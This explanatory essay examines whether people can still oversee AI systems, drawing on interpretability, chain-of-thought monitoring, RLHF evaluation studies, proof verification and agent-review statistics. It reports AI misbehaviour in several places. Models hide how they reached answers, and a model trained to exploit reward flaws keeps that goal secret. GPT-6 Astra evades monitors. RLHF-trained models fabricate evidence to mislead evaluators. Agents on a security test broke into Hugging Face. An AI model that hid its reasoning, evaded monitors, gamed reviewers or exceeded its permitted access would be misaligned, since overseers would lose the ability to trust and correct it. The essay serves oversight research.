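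A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate, and multiply it by 5. They also told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had got this number by working backwards from the hint, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. Its written steps didn't mention this. When the problem was easy, as with the square root of 64, the written steps matched the graph.

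By September 2026 there was evidence that the chain of thought was becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it evaded OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

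Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do rather than how it usually behaves. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall, and found no sign that it hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Still, overseers need a monitor most when a model is trying to evade it, so a failure then matters even if such attempts are rare. OpenAI had little commercial reason to exaggerate this weakness in its own product.

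Pachocki writes more generally that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. He thinks researchers may be able to solve these problems. The third reason is particularly relevant to a comprehension ceiling, because if more of the work moves from the written reasoning to the network's internal activity, overseers will depend more on interpretability tools that currently explain only part of that activity.

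### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Researchers are much better at showing that a model contains some mechanism than at showing that it doesn't. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring used to train it, and to keep this goal secret. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of 100 cases when they gave the model the same text without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would end a poem with a verse about the poem itself, one of its odd habits, from about 48% to 12%.

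That is good evidence that the goal was there and affected what the model wrote. But the team knew what their colleagues had planted. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a significant chance that their method would miss a dangerous mechanism, so finding nothing in an ordinary model should change people's minds only a little.

Passing an inspection lowers the risk that a model is harmful only slightly if the inspection misses most harmful models. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a harmful hidden goal, and that an inspection detects a quarter of them and never raises a false alarm. It catches 25, and 75 of the 975 models that pass still have the goal. A clean result therefore reduces the risk from 10% to about 7.7%. If the inspection instead caught 95 of the 100, only 5 of the 905 models that passed would have the goal, or about 0.6%.

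An inspection can therefore be very useful without explaining the whole model, but only if it has a high detection rate and people know what that rate is. Researchers can measure the rate for goals they planted themselves, but they can't measure it the same way for goals that arise by accident in ordinary training, because they don't know which of those they missed.

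## Can people still judge work that AI does better than they do?

An overseer who can't explain a model's internals may still be able to judge what it produces, just as editors catch mistakes in books they could not have written. Much of the hope for overseeing systems that outperform people depends on checking an answer being easier than producing it. That is true of some kinds of work but far from true of others.

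### When checking is easier than producing

A person solves a Sudoku by filling a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9. A hard puzzle can take an hour. Checking a finished grid means confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit and that the solver kept the printed ones. A child can do that in a few minutes, even if a supercomputer solved the puzzle. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

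Programs are harder to check. Suppose a program looks for a name in a sorted list by going to the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating. It finds the middle with

middle = (low + high) / 2,

where "low" and "high" are the positions at the ends of the part still in play. This looks right, and it works on any ordinary list. But Java's standard whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647. If the list has more than about a billion entries, low + high can exceed that, and the sum wraps round to a negative number. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it had contained this mistake for about nine years.

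Any programmer could read that line, but a reviewer has the harder job of judging whether the program works on every possible input. However many tests it passes, it could still fail on an input that nobody has tried.

A long plan is hard to check for a different reason. If an AI system drafts a ten-year reform of a country's pensions, each step may look sensible, but whether the reform works depends on how workers, employers and later governments respond. The plan doesn't contain that information, so a reviewer has to forecast those responses about as well as the AI system did, or wait ten years to see whether the reform worked.

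Checking work is easy when a reviewer can split the task into small checks that together cover everything that matters, and when the evidence for each check already exists. How hard the work was to produce makes little difference. The producer can also make checking easier or harder. A programmer can supply a proof that the program works, which makes the reviewer's job more like checking a Sudoku, or can hide a mistake where reviewers rarely look.

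### Training on human approval

Ordinary training can have the second effect without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make a language model helpful. People rate a sample of the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The trained model gives answers that people rate well, but those answers are better only to the extent that raters can tell which answers are better.

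*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured what happens when people can't judge a model's work. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests.

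Evaluators approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, but the answers were barely more accurate. On the reading task, with a task-specific reward model, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65%. The evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than chance. On the programming task, the share of wrong programs they approved rose by about 18 points.

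The trained models invented or cherry-picked supporting evidence, and their arguments were consistent but false. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. A probe had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models, whose faults arose by accident.

This result is fairly old and comes from small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The time limits also matter a great deal. The average passage had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, and would take nearly 16 minutes to read at Brysbaert's average speed. An evaluator could read less than a fifth of it in three minutes. The correct answers came from panels of three to five people with no time limit, so the reading task was well within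 human ability. The experiment showed that training can lead models to exploit reviewers who are in a hurry.

The programming task has a different weakness. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. They had found that evaluators wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, and this substitute for human ratings agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with one another. It is therefore not very surprising that the model learned to write programs that pass easy tests. The result is still worrying because many real reviewers may also run only a couple of easy tests.

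### When the answer key is wrong

Fatigue and confident arguments don't affect automatic tests, but the people who write the tests can make mistakes. Human reviewers screened the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses a program to test each proposed fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that models often failed, but about 82 faulty problems would still be 16% of all 500.

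Epoch AI, a research organisation, had similar trouble with FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

If a model is much weaker than the people who wrote a test, it is nearly always wrong when it disagrees with the answer key. As the model improves, more of the disagreements come from errors in the test. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 10 problems out of 100. A system that is always right scores 90, and one that has memorised the key, including its mistakes, scores 100. Memorisation is a practical concern because OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems during training. People were able to find and correct the errors in the tests once they looked, but developers had already been comparing models on the faulty versions for some time.

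### What a proof checker guarantees

People have the best chance of judging AI's work in mathematics, because a proof is supposed to contain everything needed to check it. In practice, written proofs leave out steps that a specialist can fill in, and the specialist has to notice when a missing step can't be filled in. In early 2026, First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, tested how well AI systems could write such proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the models together solved perhaps eight of the problems but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the models sometimes buried a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation or cited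 a known result as if it were stronger than it is.

A proof assistant removes much of this work. Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians, is a programming language in which people or AI systems write out every step of a proof. A fairly small program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on. The check doesn't depend on the author's reputation or on how elegant or persuasive the argument is.

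What the kernel guarantees is that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions. Someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Take the twin prime conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A careless author might write it in Lean like this:

for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with q − p ≤ 2.

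This statement has a flaw that is easy to miss. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0, so 11 − 101 = 0. Any two primes larger than N therefore satisfy the statement if p is the larger one. Lean would accept a proof that uses this, but the proof would not establish anything about twin primes.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He released a four-page note and a great deal of Lean code, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

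The code runs to 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to read it. The volunteers instead had to establish four things:

| What they checked | How |
|---|---|
| The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had already examined it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people ran it and got the same output |
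| The code proves that statement and not a similar one | Two independent tools compared them |
| Every step of the proof is valid | Several separately written checkers went through it |

Only the first of these depends mainly on people understanding mathematics, and it is small. Mathlib's statement is a few lines long, although a reader also has to trust the definitions behind it. So the checking could be split into parts, as it can for a Sudoku, and the number of lines people had to understand didn't grow with the length of the proof.

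People can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

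### A correct theorem and a different paper

People also can't assume that a Lean proof confirms the written proof published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and published both a paper and Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't match. At one point OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the Lean code needs five and so proves a weaker result. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

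In a much simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues wrote a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, whereas the original equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Because the claim itself was true, a user who saw only that the code compiled could have concluded that the false argument was sound.

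Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, people can rely on the theorem but need to check the paper separately before they build on its methods. People overseeing AI can't assume that a system's explanation matches what a machine has verified, even when both come from the same developer and nobody intends to deceive.

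### How mathematicians fared with 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced largely by a model it had not released. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, which a computer can check. Human readers had to check the rest.

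Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problem in an internal audit. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

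The true error rate may be higher than three withdrawals out of 722 suggests, because that figure only counts errors someone has found, and many of the manuscripts are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that if he had been a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, but Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he had looked at cited other people's work better than usual.

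Nearly two months later, some of the important results were still hard to understand. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified the number theorist Dongryul Kim's research, but he doubted that anyone understood the proof yet.

It is unclear how much of this is a limit of the human mind. The model's proof never had to go through an editor, and a better-written version might be much easier to follow. Readers have also sometimes got more out of a manuscript than its producers did. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which relays a New Scientist report, describes how Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and other outside researchers noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs solved a harder problem than the one it was written for.

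### Proofs too long to survey

Long before language models, mathematicians argued about proofs that nobody could read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer work through them. No person could check all the cases by hand.

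In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and see that it works. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust a computer for part of the argument, so their belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence about a machine, much as a physicist's belief rests on an instrument. The philosopher Paul Teller replied the following year that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, not what makes it a proof, so a new way of checking doesn't change the concept.

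Teller's reply is the more useful of the two to someone overseeing an AI system, who mainly needs to know whether the result is right. In 2005 Georges Gonthier had a version of the four-colour proof checked by Coq, another proof assistant. That replaced trust in one special-purpose program with trust in a small, general one that many people had examined. But Tymoczko was right that some trust in machinery remains. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug in Lean, since repaired, that allowed it to accept a false proof. This is presumably why the volunteers who examined Alpöge's proof ran several checkers, two of which come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

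Human readers are not a very reliable alternative either. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, still had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin formalized it in the proof assistant Lean and made only minor corrections. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

People who can't survey a proof lose the ability to use its ideas elsewhere or to notice that it suggests something nobody asked about. Mathematicians value these abilities more than almost anything else, and an overseer who has to anticipate what a system will do next may value them too. An overseer who only has to accept or reject a finished result can often do without them, provided that somebody can state exactly what the result should be, as mathematicians can for the Riemann hypothesis.

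### Expert judgement without a proof checker

AI research is a good example of work with no formal statement to check. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found two groups of researchers who had just submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made them public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's write-ups as if they were conference submissions.

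The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their verdicts. The agents had completed all the engineering without human help, but they had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The reviewers saw that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults.

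Ordinary peer review would have been a less reliable test. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Reviewers at such conferences often don't specialize in the question a paper addresses and have only a few hours to review it. The authors in Kirgis's study had spent months on the same problem, so they knew which tempting shortcuts didn't work and why.

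Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Bias probably doesn't explain the result, however, because the AI reviewers that the agents consulted while working never recommended acceptance either, and raised many of the same objections.

The more important limitation is that these agents did the work worse than people do. The study shows that experts can recognise poor research even when it comes with competent code and a finished-looking paper. It can't show whether they would recognise research better than their own, or notice a flaw that they would have missed in their own work. Even this easier kind of judgement took days of work from people who already knew the question well, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

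## Can people keep up with the amount of work AI agents do?

The experts in Kirgis's study recognised poor AI research, but they took days to judge two papers. If agents produce far more work than that, Bodkin and colleagues may be right that there will be too much for people to check before it becomes too difficult for them to check. This claim is easier to test than most claims about superhuman ability, because companies keep records of how long their agents run and how often people review what the agents write.

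### Agent hours and human hours

Until June 2026, OpenAI's coding agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. That is nearly 25 hours, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. In the earlier reading example, such an agent wrote enough to occupy 38 full-time readers. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for tests and experiments, but even if they wrote only a tenth as much, each researcher would need about four people to read their output.

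AI use varied widely between researchers. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, while the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

People still direct this work. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4–8 hours. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, an intervention doesn't show that anyone understood the code. A researcher may tell an agent to try again only because the result looks wrong.

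Anthropic published similar figures about its own staff in October 2026. Its agents' hours overtook its employees' hours in March, and by August the agents that employees directed ran for six times as many hours as the employees worked. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives the ratio in Anthropic's research organisations as 19 to 1. This ratio may not be comparable with OpenAI's, because the two companies may count differently. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that Anthropic assumes a 40-hour week for each employee, adds up the running time of all agents and their subagents, and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes.

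Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that these agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. An employee with five sessions open would on average have one agent working and four waiting. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. The waiting is reassuring in one sense, since a waiting agent isn't acting without supervision. But it slows the work down, and the easiest way to reduce it is to let agents go ahead without asking.

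People also spend more of their working day supervising AI. The share of interactive AI sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

Press accounts differ on how long Anthropic's non-technical staff would need to read everything their agents write. Diario TI reports more than half a working week, or about 20 hours, while Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports more than half a working day each week, or about 4 hours. Few people could fit 20 hours of reading around their other work, but many could fit 4. Engineers, who use agents more, would presumably need longer.

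### What happened to code review at one company

Programmers have long checked one another's work through pull requests. A pull request shows a proposed change to a program. A colleague normally reads it, and may comment or ask for corrections, before the change becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The engineers reached it ten months later. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

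The study reports what share of pull requests people reviewed. Applying those shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests at the start and to the 310 that replaced them:

| What people did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. Reviews with comments grew much more slowly than approvals without them. The number of reviewers rose by 50%. If each had commented on as many pull requests as before, together they would have commented on 19% of the new total, close to the actual figure of 21%. Reviewers therefore behaved almost as if each could give only a fixed amount of considered review. He et al. found the same pattern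 for the median reviewer, who commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

Automated review filled much of the gap, with the share of pull requests it covered rising from about 19% to 84%. There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and the author of an AI-written change was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

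These measures are coarse, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Developers undo only the mistakes they notice, and a flaw that makes a program hard to maintain may take years to become a problem. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit how much its engineers used it, so other companies may see smaller effects. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that less human review must quickly produce worse software.

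### What happened in public projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with October 2025 to June 2026. In both periods, another person reviewed around 80% of ordinary contributors' pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The share was about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by number of regular contributors instead of number of pull requests. A few projects with very many pull requests may explain the gap.

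Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. In projects that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed about 44% of the accounts' pull requests in June 2026. Much of the decline seems to come from newer projects that review little, rather than from established projects abandoning review.

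Even when people reviewed changes, they left fewer comments per line of code over time. In early 2024 they left about 4 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 this had fallen to 1.8 for pull requests with no sign of AI use and 1.4 for those with signs of it.

### Do fewer comments mean less understanding?

Much of this fall reflects larger pull requests. The study's monthly figures imply that a reviewed pull request with no sign of AI use averaged about 370 lines and 1.45 comments in early 2024, and about 600 lines and 1.1 comments in June 2026. Comments per line therefore fell by more than half, but comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter. The line counts also include automatically generated files and files copied from elsewhere, which a sensible reviewer wouldn't read line by line.

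A lack of comments may have other innocent explanations. Automated tools may now catch the small mistakes that used to attract comments. The author may have gone through the code with an agent before submitting it, or discussed it with colleagues on a call. And someone who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, just like someone who approves it without reading it.

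Bodkin and colleagues treat changes in these measures as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that people understand less. They add that steady measures don't prove that people still understand as much, since reviewers could keep up their usual rate of comments on spelling and layout while losing track of what the program does.

### Seventy thousand messages

People can review an agent's work later, but that may be too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

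At a minute each, reading 70,000 items would take one person 1,167 hours, or about 29 working weeks. METR published its findings 37 days after OpenAI identified the agents as its own, and six people reading full time could have read everything in that period. A volume like this therefore doesn't make it very hard to work out afterwards what happened, but following it live would be harder. If the agents sent all of it during the three days of the attack, keeping up would have taken 16 people reading around the clock, with others to relieve them.

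The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company's own agents were identified as the probable source on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. That day, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments.

Slow reading is probably not the main reason for the delay, because someone who had seen even a few of the messages early on might have recognised that something was wrong. OpenAI lacked a way to bring the right messages to a person's attention in time, which is a different problem from having too few people to read every message.

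### Approval fatigue and lost skill

Many agents ask for permission before they take certain actions, such as running a command or changing a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how people who repeatedly approve such requests stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Oversight can then be weak even though the agent must wait for a person to agree.

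It is easy to fall into the habit of approving requests without reading them. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Someone who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.9% of the time and approves a harmful request once every ten working days on average. If the harm isn't immediately visible, they have no sign that they have stopped supervising. A more reliable agent could make this worse by making harmful requests rarer, like the rare tools in the visual-search experiment.

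Experienced developers also take shortcuts. They may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts usually work, and busy people can hardly do without them. But Wen's experiment showed that training can produce programs that pass simple tests and are still wrong, so the shortcuts may fail in just the cases where people need them.

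Supervisors may also lose the skills they need over time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the machine fails. This loss of skill matters more because the situations in which a good machine fails are likely to be difficult for a person too.

Other people may never acquire the skills. Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Bodkin and colleagues, using AI in these experiments impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without saving significant time on average. Much of supervising a coding agent is reading and debugging code.

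Changes in hiring could add to this. The share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, even though the company tripled in size in a year and its technical hiring grew. If many companies made the same change, fewer people would gain experience writing software before they had to supervise agents that write it.

Losing a skill is not always dangerous. Most programmers can't read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, and they rarely need to, because compilers follow fixed rules and have been tested for decades. Agents may one day deserve similar trust for some tasks. Until then, the people supervising them need enough skill to notice mistakes, even if they would be slow to write the code themselves.

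### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand each system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Overseers should also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

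Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do but sets no general limit on how many decisions one overseer may handle, or how quickly. A company could therefore train an overseer well and provide a well-designed screen, but still assign that person far more cases than anyone could consider properly. The article would also have little effect on most of the agents in this section, since "high-risk" generally refers to uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, not to coding inside an AI company.

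### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "cognitive integrity threshold", the least a person must still understand about a task for their oversight to be meaningful. This is less than they would need to do the task alone. A software developer wouldn't have to remember a programming language's syntax, but would have to know what must always remain true while the program runs, how it could fail and the reasons for its design. A doctor could use AI to diagnose patients, but would need to be able to list the plausible diagnoses, spot contradictions and tell when to escalate a case.

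They also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. While an AI system's output is mostly correct, people can approve it without understanding it and nothing goes visibly wrong. When something unusual happens, they have to work out which assumption failed. If their understanding has dropped too far, they can't, even if they notice the problem at once.

A sharp threshold is plausible for one person facing one emergency, since that person either can or can't work out what happened. But emergencies vary in difficulty, so across many of them, the share that people fail to handle could rise gradually as their understanding declines. The proposal would still be useful in that case, because a hospital or software company has to set some minimum, just as examiners set a pass mark although knowledge comes in degrees. Choosing the minimum is hard because it protects nobody if it is too low,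 and companies will probably ignore it or stop using helpful systems if it is too high.

### Audits that can stop the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose enforcing such a minimum inside AI companies through comprehension audits. Independent experts choose a piece of research or engineering and study it. Then, at short notice, they question the people responsible for it, for about 90 minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect. If the team fails, the company can't release anything that depends on the work until it has fixed the problem, and repeated failures have wider consequences.

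One of their invented examples shows how an audit might find a problem that ordinary records would miss. A team has built software that tests versions of a model and automatically passes on the one with the highest score. Colleagues have reviewed every pull request, and the team can explain the overall design. An auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early. The team leader says the software leaves that run out of the ranking. A colleague then checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an incomplete run could win. Nobody on the team knows whether this has already happened, and the team fails the audit.

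Auditors would not need to examine everything. If a fraction f of a company's work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work fails, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% fails, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. For a pilot with 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit. That is a lot of time for one piece of work but small compared with the total effort of a large AI company.

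People may also try harder to understand their work if they expect questions about it, a benefit this calculation doesn't include. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred to automation less.

No company has tried these audits yet. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it, and a company that fears falling behind competitors may weaken the rules. A company could also count hundreds of agent runs as one piece of work. A team might then explain the work convincingly in outline while knowing little about the details, though good follow-up questions would make that harder.

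A more basic objection is that audits could block correct work. Commelin's team verified Scholze's proof in Lean without fully understanding it, and this didn't make the result less certain. Requiring human understanding makes less sense when a machine can verify exactly what people care about. The case for audits is much stronger for AI research, where no such verification exists and a hidden mistake may end up in a trained model. Even there, audits would leave a large gap, because Bodkin and colleagues don't expect anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does. A team could pass by understanding how it built the model, even if nobody understood the model's internals.

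### Exceptions and random samples

Companies are already moving towards supervision by exception, a less demanding approach in which people let agents proceed and step in only when something seems wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study in which experienced users moved from approving each step to interrupting when there was a problem. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a future stage in which hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people monitor them by exception. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying in July 2026 that Anthropic was "pushing toward" this stage.

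Less intervention is not necessarily a bad sign. Anthropic found that its employees' average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A good manager also interferes less as an employee improves. Supervision by exception also avoids approval fatigue, because people review a few suspicious cases instead of a long series of harmless ones.

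People who supervise this way see only what an alarm or their own suspicion brings to their attention. If the alarm misses a certain kind of mistake, they may conclude that all is well. To catch such mistakes, they can also check a random sample of the actions that raised no alarm. If 300 randomly chosen actions contain no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the actions that raised no alarm are faulty, whether there were 10,000 of them or 10 million. The amount of this checking therefore needn't grow with the agents' output, as long as the checker can recognise a mistake. A minimum level of understanding matters most here, because the sample is useless if the checker approves everything.

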